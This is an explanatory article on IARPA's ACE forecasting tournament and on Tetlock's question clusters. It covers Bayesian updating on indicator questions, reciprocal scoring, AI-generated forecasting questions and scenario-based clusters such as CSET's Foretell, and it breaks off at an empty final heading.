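# Question generation and question clusters after IARPA's ACE tournament

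## Why accurate ACE forecasts did not answer policy questions

In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to defined future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, ran a large tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). The winning team showed that volunteers, with a little training and some statistics, could forecast political events up to about a year ahead much better than a plain average of a crowd. However, the questions had to be narrow, and the answers often told policymakers little about the matters that worried them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led the winning team with Barbara Mellers, later proposed to close this gap with question clusters, which are sets of small, checkable questions that together bear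 on one large question.

### The tournament

In June 2010, IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010) invited research teams to apply. According to the call, many events that matter to national security are too rare or too varied to provide enough data for a statistical model, so analysts have to rely on judgment. Earlier research suggested that a mathematical combination of many independent judgments is more accurate than either single experts or committees, and IARPA wanted to know how much further this method could be improved. Teams were to beat the unweighted average of a separate group of forecasters by 20% in the first year and by more than 50% in the fourth.

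Five university-based teams competed. According to a US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, each team recruited its own forecasters and sent their combined probabilities to an independent evaluator every day, on about 100 questions a year. Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, began with 2,246 people. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that they were mostly American and mostly men, that all had at least a bachelor's degree, and that almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Those who answered enough questions received $150 for the first year, regardless of their accuracy. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the project's four-year total as more than a million forecasts on over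 500 events.

One question, released on 9 September 2011, was "Who will be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012?" Another, which *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* gives as an example, was "Will North Korea launch a multi-stage missile before May 10th, 2014?" A third was whether the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, would "resign, lose re-election/confidence vote, or otherwise vacate office" before 1 January 2012. The deadline and the list of ways to leave office are there so that nobody can argue afterwards about whether the event happened. In the first two years, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, with a range of 2 to 418 days.

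IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability forecast. An outcome counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. ACE used the two-outcome form, which adds the squared errors for the event happening and not happening. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, and therefore a 30% chance of not happening, the score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18 if it happens and 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 2, and a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. The evaluators averaged scores over all the days a question was open, so being right early improved a forecaster's score.

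Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q, the expected score is 2[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²], which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.42 by stating 70%, but 0.50 by stating 90% to look decisive, which is the same score as a forecast of 50% would get.

On this measure the Good Judgment Project won every year. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best method of combining forecasts beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. Better recruits, an hour or less of training in probability, and teamwork or prediction markets each contributed roughly 10%. The algorithm contributed the most, about 35%. It gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the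 average away from 50%. The reasoning was that forecasters who hold different pieces of information know more together than their average suggests. The project also put the top 2% of each year's forecasters, the superforecasters, into separate teams, where they kept their lead the following year.

The same combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of days, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the status quo usually holds. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, a seminar for scientists and technologists, Tetlock (2015) estimated that it had held on about 70% of the latest year's questions, so someone who always predicted no change would have been right on most of them. The Brier comparisons are better evidence of skill because the control group faced the same questions. Tetlock also conceded that the tournament had never shown superforecasters reliably beating large financial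 markets.

### Two obstacles to asking the big question

Tetlock told the seminar that policymakers care about matters such as the stability of the eurozone, Vladimir Putin's intentions, and the robustness of the Chinese economy and political system. He said none of these can go into a forecasting tournament. They fail the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will China become more aggressive?" fails because a clairvoyant would have to ask towards whom, by what measure and by when. Questions that sound much more concrete can also fail. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) notes that people were still debating in 2023 whether the uneasy truces in parts of Syria counted as a cessation of hostilities.

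Tournament questions are strictly defined because tournaments were meant to replace vague predictions. When a columnist warns that a policy "might" provoke a backlash, readers take that to mean anything from about 10% to about 90%, as Tetlock complained in an earlier session of the same seminar, and no one can hold the columnist to it. A numerical probability removes that ambiguity, but a vague question would still let a forecaster who had said 80% dispute what had happened.

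Forecasters in ACE had to estimate the probability that French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. Some with strong views treated this as a question about whether Israel had killed him, answered no, and so gave too low a probability. According to Tetlock, the investigators did find polonium. The best superforecasters had considered several ways it could have got into the body, including an Israeli assassination. They were right about the laboratory result, but it did not settle the argument over whether Israel had killed him.

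The other obstacle is distance in time. Even if someone wrote a precise question about Chinese policy in 2040, ACE gives little reason to trust the answer. Accuracy depended heavily on how close a question was to closing, even within a single question. The Brier scores below come from the second year of Mellers and colleagues' experiments and cover questions that were open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
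|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Teams with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Random guessing on that year's questions would have scored 0.53, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). Untrained individuals in the first week were therefore only a little better than chance at forecasting events that were typically a few months away. Some of the later improvement took little skill, because by the last week the news had often nearly settled the question.

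Tetlock told the seminar that superforecasters could assign probabilities 400 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters could at 80 days. The comparison rests on curves by the researcher Mark Steyvers that plot correct alarms against false ones. *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, makes a more modest claim, which Kokotajlo quotes, that superforecasters were more accurate at 300 days than regular forecasters at 100. Either gain is remarkable but amounts to less than a year, while a government choosing a fleet or a treaty has to live with the choice for decades.

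The accuracy of forecasts beyond a year is largely guesswork, because most ACE questions closed within a year. Kokotajlo reads the evidence as showing that geopolitical events are somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty. Before ACE, Tetlock had collected about 29,000 predictions, many of them longer-range, from 284 experts and found that the experts had trouble outperforming even simple statistical models. That study probably understates how accurate such forecasts can be, because it promised its experts anonymity and had no public winners, so they had little reason to try hard. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) includes a hypothetical curve of accuracy declining out to 2040, but it assumes that accuracy stays somewhat above chance. The claim that long-range political forecasts are worthless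 is therefore also unproven.

Distant questions pose a second problem, which better forecasters would not solve: nobody can score a forecast about 2040 until 2040. The Good Judgment Project needed scores to identify superforecasters, weight people by their records and tune its algorithm. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, a paper that draws on a rival team's data, points out that near deadlines allowed IARPA to check any of this. With distant questions, the tournament would have lost its evidence that anyone was good at answering them.

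### Rigor against relevance

Tetlock described the result as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. A rigorous question resolves unambiguously within a set period, while a relevant one bears on a debate policymakers are having. The most rigorous questions tend to be about small events, each of which has only a slight bearing on the larger debate.

Tetlock's first example was Spanish bond yields, the interest that investors demand for lending to Spain. During the eurozone's debt crisis, a rise in Spanish yields relative to German ones was a sign of worry about Spain, and ACE asked about it. The yield on the closing date is easy to look up, but yields also move with central bank policy and the general appetite for risk. A finance minister who knew the future figure exactly would still not know whether the currency union would survive. Tetlock's answer to what the bond yield tells you about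 the viability of the eurozone was "Well, not very much." He was nearly as dismissive of his second example, a clash between the Chinese and Philippine navies in the South China Sea. Such a clash is easy to define and verify, but it might result from a decision in Beijing to push its neighbours harder or from a captain's misjudgment, and an observer who wants to read China's intentions has to know which.

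Tetlock said some critics compare the tournaments' focus on accuracy to a drunkard looking for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there, and he largely accepted the comparison. Researchers had a well-developed literature on measuring accuracy but nothing similar on measuring the quality of questions, so tournaments improved accuracy. Forecasters were ranked on leaderboards, while question writers received no score, and Tetlock acknowledged that his project had not explicitly rewarded good questions. Karger and colleagues still had to address the charge that the first tournaments were games of trivial pursuits, and *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* lists relevance and cost as two obstacles to the wide use of tournament methods in practical decisions.

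### Who chose the questions

IARPA planned for each team to nominate 50 problems before every round, along with the sources that would settle them, and for the programme manager to assign the same set to all teams. Tetlock recalled that the intelligence community wrote the questions at first, then handed the job in the third year to the Good Judgment Project, where a group of political scientists wrote them.

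Kokotajlo adds that the selectors looked for questions to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. This is sensible for a contest, because if everyone agrees that an event is nearly certain, the outcome does little to separate good forecasters from bad ones, and a hundred questions about events with a 1% chance would produce, on average, one occurrence. But the events governments fear most are often improbable. A tournament built this way will have few questions about nuclear war, and its results are weak evidence of how well the winners would judge that risk.

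IARPA did choose subjects of practical interest. Mellers and colleagues say in their 2023 article that the questions came from scenarios that intelligence analysts "routinely confront", such as naval clashes in the South China Sea and the spillover from Syria's civil war. The 2010 call also provided for conditional questions. One sample question was how fast the eurozone would grow in 2012 if a given country defaulted in 2011, which is close to what a treasury official might want to know. Some conditional questions did run in the tournament.

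Sometimes the narrow question and the big one are the same, as in Scotland's 2014 independence referendum. The vote had a date and an official count, and its result was what the government in London needed to know. The polls were fairly close and London bookmakers offered nearly even odds, but the superforecasters stayed at around a 15% chance of secession, apart from a brief rise to about 30% after one poll put the secessionists ahead. Scotland voted to stay in the United Kingdom.

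Few of the matters on Tetlock's list have an official count. He complained that a decision-maker learns too little from one answer about one bond market or one naval clash, and he suggested keeping such questions and grouping them into clusters.

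## Building a question cluster and updating on it

To build a question cluster, a writer starts with a big question, such as whether China will become more aggressive, and looks for smaller indicator questions that will have clear answers within a year or two. Tetlock used the name "question clusters" in his 2015 seminar. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Tetlock, March 8, 2016* (2016) uses the fuller name, "Bayesian question clusters", as a heading. These are the notes of a meeting with the grantmaking organisation, which wanted to forecast the long-term results of its grants. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should shift a probability.

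### From a big question to indicators

No one will score the big question, so it does not have to pass the clairvoyance test, but it does have to be definite enough for people to describe what they would expect to see soon if the answer were yes and what they would expect if it were no. Both descriptions are necessary because the same event may be likely under either answer. A more aggressive China would probably spend more on its armed forces, but a China with unchanged intentions and a growing economy might too, in which case an observer learns very little from a larger defence budget.

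Tetlock's list for China had six topics: attempts to interdict American naval forces in part of the western Pacific, a clash with Japan around disputed islands in the East China Sea, fishing rights in the South China Sea, moves against the Philippines at Second Thomas Shoal, drone sales, and defence spending. Each topic still has to be turned into a question with a date and a source. For example, "fishing rights" could become "Will the Chinese coast guard detain the crew of a foreign fishing boat before the end of next year?" Forecasters in a tournament would then assign probabilities to all the questions, and Tetlock hoped the results would shift opinion towards a more pessimistic or optimistic view of China's intentions over the next one, two or four years. In 2015, he said nobody had yet done this on a large scale.

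Karger and colleagues recommend indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with each other, so that each adds new information. They also warn against dramatic events that will almost certainly not happen. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly change estimates of the risk of nuclear extinction, but they put its probability below 0.001%, so a question about it will nearly always resolve "no" and forecasters will learn nothing from it. Naval skirmishes that kill a few people are more likely, at perhaps 1% to 10%, but have far less bearing on extinction. Good indicators fall somewhere between these two examples.

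The weight of an indicator is its likelihood ratio, the probability of the event if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the event is useless as evidence. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a conference interview, Tetlock showed a cluster on whether autonomous robotic warfare would be widespread by 2025. Subject-matter experts had assigned a ratio of 2.5 to a Boston Dynamics robot completing an army navigation course without a tether by 2020, and 2.0 to an unmanned aircraft defeating a human pilot in a simulated dogfight by the same year. Tetlock did not vouch for these figures, which he said depended on the experts' accuracy. The ratios are modest, and someone who started at 10% and treated the two events as independent would move to about 36% if both happened.

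A single ratio applies only if the event occurs. A ratio of 2.5 could come from probabilities of 50% and 20%, or from 5% and 2%. In the first case, the event's failure to occur would be fair evidence against the hypothesis, with a ratio of 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. In the second, it would be almost no evidence, with a ratio of about 0.97. Question writers should therefore record both probabilities before anyone knows the outcome.

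### Updating on three indicators

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance to the hypothesis that China is becoming more aggressive, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The analyst has three indicators, each with a 40% chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Each indicator therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.2 = 2 if it occurs and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 if it does not. Suppose also that the indicators are independent given the hypothesis, meaning that someone who already knew whether China was becoming more aggressive would learn nothing about one indicator from the outcome of another.

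If all three events occur, the odds become 0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2, a probability of 67%. If none occurs, the odds become 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.105, a probability of about 9.5%.

| Indicators that occur | Chance of this result | Updated probability of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 9.5% |
| One | 39% | 22% |
| Two | 13% | 43% |
| Three | 2% | 67% |

There is only a 2% chance that all three events will occur. About 85% of the time, at most one will occur, and the probability of the hypothesis will end at 22% or lower. If exactly one occurs, that probability barely changes, because the two events that didn't happen nearly cancel the evidence from the one that did. An analyst who counted only the clashes in the news, and not the ones that failed to happen, would gradually become too alarmed.

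The 67% also assumes that the three indicators are independent. If they were a collision at Second Thomas Shoal, a Philippine protest about the collision and an emergency meeting about the protest, all three would reflect the same event. The analyst should then apply the ratio of 2 only once, which would raise the hypothesis to 33%.

Tetlock's list for China has a milder version of this problem. A single order to the coast guard might produce both a fishing dispute and a confrontation at the shoal, while drone sales probably depend on quite different decisions. The right ratio for the second event is the one that takes the first into account. After a fishing dispute, a confrontation might have a 70% chance if the hypothesis is true and 60% if it is false. Its ratio then falls from 2 to about 1.2, and the two events together raise the probability of the hypothesis to 37%, instead of the 50%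 it would reach if they were independent. Some correlation is unavoidable because every indicator in a cluster depends on the same hypothesis. The error comes from correlation that would remain even if the analyst knew the answer to the big question. This is difficult to track by hand with six indicators, and *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* suggests using formal Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that record which variables depend on which others and how strongly.

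Policymakers will often want to use a cluster before its questions resolve. The analyst's figures imply that each indicator starts with a 24% chance of occurring (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 20%). Suppose the tournament's forecast for one of them then rises to 34%. The probability of the hypothesis would be 33.3% if the event occurred and 15.8% if it did not, so the analyst should now put it at 0.34 × 33.3% + 0.66 × 15.8%, or about 21.8%. The ten-point rise in the forecast therefore raises the probability of the hypothesis by less than two points.

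This holds only if the news bears on the hypothesis through that indicator alone. A Philippine decision to send more supply ships to the shoal might be news of this kind, because it makes a clash more likely without revealing anything about Beijing. But forecasters might have read a leaked speech and raised their forecast only because they now thought China more aggressive. For the indicator to reach 34% for this reason alone, the hypothesis would have to be at 70% (0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34%). The same ten-point rise could therefore imply a probability of 21.8% or 70% for the hypothesis. A policymaker who sees only the tournament's probabilities cannot tell which is right, so forecasters also have to give their reasons. A policymaker who has also read the speech has to avoid counting it twice.

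### Whether separate events reveal an intention

At the seminar, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that several hostile acts by China might not mean the country had become more aggressive, because each might be a brief response to a particular situation and none would necessarily mean that China would choose aggression on something big. Tetlock replied that a cluster covers several somewhat distinct kinds of behaviour. He conceded that the events did not necessarily imply anything about the larger decision, but said they tip a debate one way or the other.

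Levi's doubt is about the likelihood ratios. If local quarrels produce clashes about as often when China's intentions are peaceful as when they are not, the ratio is close to 1, and a longer list of clashes will not help. Tetlock is right that an indicator needs only a ratio different from 1 to be useful. But he does not give the ratio in his reply, and people who disagree about how Chinese policy works will also disagree about the ratio. W. Daniel Hillis, another participant, remarked that the link between the small questions and a decision depends on a model of the world. He suggested that superforecasters offer alternative stories of what might happen along with their probabilities.

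### Who should write the questions

Tetlock would have people who know the subject generate the questions. According to Open Philanthropy's 2016 notes, he thought that knowledge of a field might be especially useful for this and that forecasting skill might not carry over. He doubted that an experienced writer of tournament questions would do better than a trained member of the organisation's own staff. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he said that experts are really good at generating interesting questions but that he was less sure about their answers. These are impressions from practice, and they are not entirely consistent. According to the same 2016 notes, specialists usually out-forecast outside generalists in workshops run by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of his project.

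Experts set the likelihood ratios in the robot cluster, which fits poorly with his division of labour. Each ratio consists of two conditional forecasts, and he trusts experts less with forecasting than with writing questions. A sponsor could have specialists write the questions and then ask people with good forecasting records for the conditional probabilities.

Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2014 that opposing schools of thought should make "reputational bets" and agree in advance how the results would change their confidence. For example, before the ACE results came in, psychologists who disagree about general intelligence could have agreed to adjust their views according to whether a test of abstract pattern recognition predicted forecasting accuracy. By 2015, Tetlock had extended the idea to economic policy. Keynesians and supporters of austerity would each nominate ten or twenty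 questions they expected to answer better than the other side, and a side would win by being more accurate on both sets. Ideally, well-known commentators would nominate questions themselves and state how far they would change their minds if the answers went against them.

The advance statement is more valuable than the contest, because a camp might win the contest simply by having better forecasters. A promised change of mind amounts to a likelihood ratio. A camp that says it would not change its estimate has admitted that the question cannot persuade it, and the organisers can look for a better one. But even honest updating may take a long time to produce agreement. Suppose two camps start at 20% and 60% and accept a likelihood ratio of 2 for each of three independent events. After one event they stand at 33% and 75%, slightly further apart than before, and after all three they stand at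 67% and 92%.

Tetlock expected famous commentators to be hard to recruit. Their followers already expect them to win, so the best they can plausibly do is keep the reputation they have.

### Scoring what cannot resolve

Drazen Prelec, an MIT researcher who worked with the Good Judgment Project in its third and fourth years, suggested a way to resolve the big question itself. Besides predicting the indicators for Russia, forecasters would predict whether an expert panel would judge at the end of 2016 that Russia had become more aggressive than in 2015. Nobody would have to define "more aggressive", because the panel's verdict would resolve the question. Tetlock called this a "silver standard" and compared it to predicting a beauty contest.

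The drawback is that forecasters are then predicting opinions about Russia, and if the panel shares a mistake, the forecasters who anticipate it get the best scores. The method is safest when the verdict is fairly obvious, as Tetlock thought it often would be. Panels could also help check the likelihood ratios, which would otherwise be based on guesswork. After enough verdicts, a sponsor could count how often each kind of indicator had occurred before a "yes" and before a "no".

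Karger and colleagues, drawing on a 2017 paper by Tetlock on "full-inference-cycle" tournaments, wanted to reward people for writing good questions as well as for answering them. Their main tool is reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into two teams and ask each team to predict the other's median judgment. They can score the predictions as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about a pandemic 25 years away. Since neither team can see the other's work, the best way to predict the other's answer should be to estimate the truth carefully. This fails if the teams collude or settle on a lazy answer that both can guess, so the rules have to make doing so impractical. Karger and others had found in 2021 that people who predicted one another's forecasts were often about as accurate as people who predicted the events themselves. That comparison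 covers only the short run, and nobody knows how well it holds over decades.

To train question writers, Karger and colleagues would have teams practise on games such as Battleship, where a computer can calculate which questions an ideal player would ask. Each team would then draw up a conditional tree, a sequence of early events that change the probability of a final outcome, and an independent team would try to predict that tree under reciprocal scoring. This should push the first team to drop unnecessary branches and add missing ones.

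A panel of superforecasters also estimates the chance of a later outcome X twice, once supposing that an early event A happens and once supposing that it does not. The score for a question about A is the Evidence Ratio:

Evidence Ratio = |mean P(X if A) − mean P(X if not A)| ÷ (ε + average standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how much the forecasters disagree within each case, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In an illustration by Karger and colleagues, A is AI doing well on a programming test by 2030, and X is annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045. The forecasters give X a 45% chance if A happens and 10% if it does not. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, the ratio would be about 3.5. A question about whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series would score about zero, because forecasters would give the same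 estimate of growth either way.

A question can therefore score well if forecasters think it is informative and agree about why, even if they are all wrong. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. The formula also has no term for the probability of A, so a question about a nuclear attack on Tokyo could earn an excellent score however unlikely the attack is. Value of information, a measure that researchers later applied to questions about AI, includes that probability.

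### Questions written by AI

Writing questions takes a lot of work, and AI can now do much of it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produced 1,499 questions in six days in autumn 2025. AI agents started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents then rejected questions that were ambiguous, hard to check or poor tests of forecasting skill.

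Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the final questions were verifiable and unambiguous. The estimate comes from an expert who checked 100 of them and would have cancelled three. Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions, has cancelled about 8% of its questions. Outside forecasters who rated a sample of the AI's questions accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or otherwise uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or flawed.

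The filters test rigor and difficulty, but not whether an answer would change the forecast on a larger question. Bosse and colleagues treat relevance to decisions as a secondary quality because it depends on who is deciding, and they relied largely on the choice of source texts to make the questions consequential. Some of their instructions could even make questions less useful in a cluster. The agents aim for questions with a probability between 30% and 70% and may change a numerical threshold to reach that range, but the most uncertain threshold may not be the one that would worry a policymaker. The instructions also suggest replacing a question about war between China and Taiwan with one about whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. The replacement is easier to resolve, but it would not count a naval blockade.

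One of Bosse and colleagues' experiments bears on relevance. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions meant to be informative about the main one. A model researched and forecast these, and a second model used the results in its final forecast of the main question. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, on a version of the scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 0.25. The gain is small, and some of it may come from the extra research, which was done two days after the original. The main questions all resolved by the end of the year, so Bosse and colleagues could measure whether the subquestions had helped. Running the same check on a cluster about China's intentions would first require agreement on what counts as the answer.

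## Linking scenarios to forecast questions

A question cluster has to start from a big question, and scenario planners already have a supply of them. Scenario planning means describing several plausible futures, usually without probabilities, so that an organisation can prepare for more than one. Tetlock and Peter Scoblic, a consultant on strategic foresight, combined scenario planning with question clusters in *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021), which first appeared in the magazine Foreign Affairs in October 2020 and was then reprinted in the forecasting journal Foresight. Tetlock had sketched the idea at his 2015 seminar, where he suggested taking a scenario from the US intelligence community's Global Trends reports, such as a collapse of China by 2025, and asking what observers would be more likely to see in 2016 if history were on that path than if it were not.

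### Scenarios and single forecasts

Scenario planning grew out of American nuclear strategy. The Allies had used statistics to improve their tactics during the Second World War, and afterwards the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the US Air Force had set up, tried to plan a nuclear war the same way. Its first model recommended a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers without bombs, because the country lacked the fissile material to arm them. The planes were only meant to overwhelm Soviet air defences, and the model gave no weight to the pilots' lives. RAND had no better data to use, because two nuclear powers had never fought a nuclear war. Herman Kahn, a mathematician and physicist there, turned to invented cases instead. He thought they would give strategists "ersatz experience" to compare with a real crisis.

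Businesses later adopted the method and made it more orderly. In the best-known version, planners pick two important uncertainties and describe the four worlds that result from combining their extremes. They then "backcast", assuming that one of these worlds has come about and working out what conditions produced it. RAND's 2020 report on Chinese grand strategy ended with four futures for 2050. Triumphant China dominates the world in most domains, Ascendant China is the leading power in Asia and some other regions, Stagnant China has low growth and social unrest, and Imploding China faces a crisis that threatens its existence. Scoblic and Tetlock sort the four roughly into a two-by-two matrix of this kind, according to how strong China's leaders are and how well its economy does.

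These futures range from dominance to collapse, and no government can prepare fully for all of them. Vivid scenarios can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story less probable but often more convincing. People may think a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause, which can't be true because the second includes the first.

Single forecasts, by contrast, are too narrow, as the ACE questions had shown. Even a forecast about an obviously important event leaves out its consequences. For example, the probability that Vladimir Putin will give up power within two years does not indicate how Russia would treat the United States afterwards.

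Scoblic and Tetlock propose deriving a cluster of near-term questions from each scenario and giving the questions to forecasters. If the forecasts in a cluster all move in the same direction, the government may want to adjust its strategy. As the questions resolve, analysts revise the scenarios and write new questions.

### Three questions about China in 2050

The essay contains three sample questions for Triumphant China:

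- Will China have de facto control of Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea that Taiwan holds, on 31 December 2020?
- Will China's GDP grow by more than 10% in 2023?
- When will China's state broadcaster, the China Global Television Network, have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America, its US government counterpart?

Taiwan still held Itu Aba at the end of 2020, and China reported growth of 5.2% for 2023. The audience question is harder to settle because, as printed, it doesn't specify a survey. In March 2025, the Trump administration put nearly all of Voice of America's staff on leave, so a Chinese lead after that date might be due more to this decision than to any success by Beijing.

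The two clear answers should have changed an analyst's estimate very little. Suppose the analyst began with a 25% chance of Triumphant China. Suppose also that China had a 10% chance of taking the island by the deadline under that scenario and a 2% chance otherwise, and that the chances of growth above 10% were 5% and 1%. Either event would have been strong evidence for the scenario, with a likelihood ratio of 5. Neither happened, and the likelihood ratios for their absence are 0.92 and 0.96, which together lower the probability from 25% to about 23%. These inputs are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar result. The question about the island had less than three months to run, and China had not grown by 10% in a year since 2010. China could also become the world's leading power by 2050 with much slower growth.

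A threshold near 5% would have been better, because economists disagreed about whether China would reach it, and a miss would have been some evidence for Stagnant China. But the Chinese government publishes the growth figure, and some outside economists thought the true number for 2023 was far lower, so the government might well report 5% even if the economy were stagnant.

All three questions are about signs of triumph, so a "no" to each would leave an analyst with hardly any idea which of the other three futures was more likely. Scoblic and Tetlock did not present the questions as a finished cluster, and they said that a rise in the forecast for Itu Aba from 10% to 20% would be immediately useful to the US Navy but should not decide the argument about 2050.

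### Comparison with indications and warnings

Intelligence agencies already watch for early signs of trouble, a practice they call "indications and warnings". In the early 1960s, American analysts listed actions, such as large troop manoeuvres, that might precede an attack by the Soviet Union and China. Scoblic and Tetlock claim that question clusters have four advantages over this practice.

One gain is precision, because a question that passes the clairvoyance test has to specify how many troops count as a large manoeuvre, so nobody can stretch the definition later. But an agency could tighten the wording of its old list without running a tournament. Ambiguities also get through easily, as the question about African television shows.

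Scoblic and Tetlock also expect clusters to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. Questions that could disprove a hypothesis are often the most informative, so a cluster chosen for diagnostic value should include more of them. This benefit depends entirely on how analysts choose the questions. As the worked example shows, an analyst who believes in the Triumphant China scenario can fill a cluster with dramatic signs of triumph and have almost no reason to lower their confidence when those signs fail to appear.

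They argue that a varied cluster, like a varied share portfolio, limits the damage from any one bad pick. They cite a study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often poor judges of which current events would matter to history. Axios' *A new science of prediction* adds that journalists ignored the 2012 paper on the gene-editing technique CRISPR, whose discoverers won a Nobel Prize eight years later. Diversity helps against a single mistaken signpost, but not if the people choosing the signposts have all missed what matters, and these examples suggest that they often will. Scoblic warned in an interview, *The Only Winning Move*, that correlated questions amount to looking for the same thing in two places, but he was more worried that people would use the method badly and believe they had used it well.

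The fourth and most distinctive advantage is that a forecast can rise before anything on a list of indications happens, which gives a government time to act. The list itself gives warning only once something on it happens. But a warning based on a forecast is only as reliable as the forecast, and a false alarm may be expensive. The first trial of the method produced results against which this advantage can be checked.

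### Foretell's three scenarios for 2025

In 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, started a public forecasting site, Foretell. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe its method as a simplified version of Tetlock's proposal. They built a matrix from two uncertainties, whether tensions between the United States and China would rise or fall and whether the American AI industry would boom or decline. They dropped the combination of falling tensions and a declining industry because experts thought it unlikely, which left three scenarios:

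- In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions rise while AI booms. Economic and security goals keep colliding, and the Defense Department and the AI industry are deeply divided.
- In "Virtually Integrated", tensions fall and AI booms, with the help of a remote, global workforce.
- In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise, the economy deteriorates, and the AI industry comes to depend more on defence money.

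They then broke each scenario into predictors (the near-term trends that would lead to it) and chose one or more measurable quantities, or metrics, for each. For tensions, the metrics were trade between the two countries, the share of US "O" visas (for people of extraordinary ability) going to Chinese nationals, American public opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. Foretell's roughly 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students in relevant fields, saw the past values of each metric and predicted future ones.

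To find where the crowd expected a break with the past, Page and colleagues also projected each metric forward with a standard smoothing formula. They calculated the "trend departure" by dividing the gap between the crowd's forecast and this projection by the projection's 95% confidence interval. For trade in goods in 2021, the crowd forecast $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. The interval was $156 billion, so the trend departure was 142/156, or about 0.9. Dividing by the interval puts metrics on a common scale and gives less weight to gaps in metrics that have varied widely in the past.

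The departures for the four tension metrics were 0.9 for trade, 1.1 for visas, 0.5 for public opinion and 0 for airspace, an average of about 0.6. Page and colleagues point out that someone who cared most about trade could give it half the weight, visas and public opinion a fifth each, and airspace a tenth, which raises the average to about 0.8.

| Predictor | Trend departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
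|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tensions | 0.6 | Up | Down | Up |
| Defense Department investment in AI | 0.2 | Up | Down | Up |
| Commercial investment in AI | 0.2 | Down | Up | Up |
| Skilled migration | −0.3 | Down | Up | Not a predictor |
| Remote tech work | 5.2 | Stable or down | Up | Not a predictor |

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely and were close to each other. But trend departure is not a probability, since it can exceed 1 (one value was 5.2). It is not a likelihood ratio either, because nobody estimated how probable each value would be under each scenario. A large departure shows that the crowd expects a surprise, which may be equally likely in two scenarios. For example, higher defence spending on AI is a predictor of both leading scenarios, so it cannot distinguish between them.

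The largest departure by far was for remote work, and it favoured Virtually Integrated, which Page and colleagues thought less likely. The pandemic had just emptied offices, which was a huge break with the past but weak evidence that relations with China would improve. If each departure counts as positive when it fits a scenario and negative when it does not, the simple average is about 0.9 for Virtually Integrated, 0.3 for Tense Economic-Security Balance and −0.9 for Domestic & Securitized. This would reverse their conclusion. They chose not to combine predictors into a score for each scenario because they thought that, with so few metrics, doing so would magnify errors without adding insight. That was sensible, but it means their ranking came from their own reading of the table rather than a calculation.

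### How the forecasts turned out

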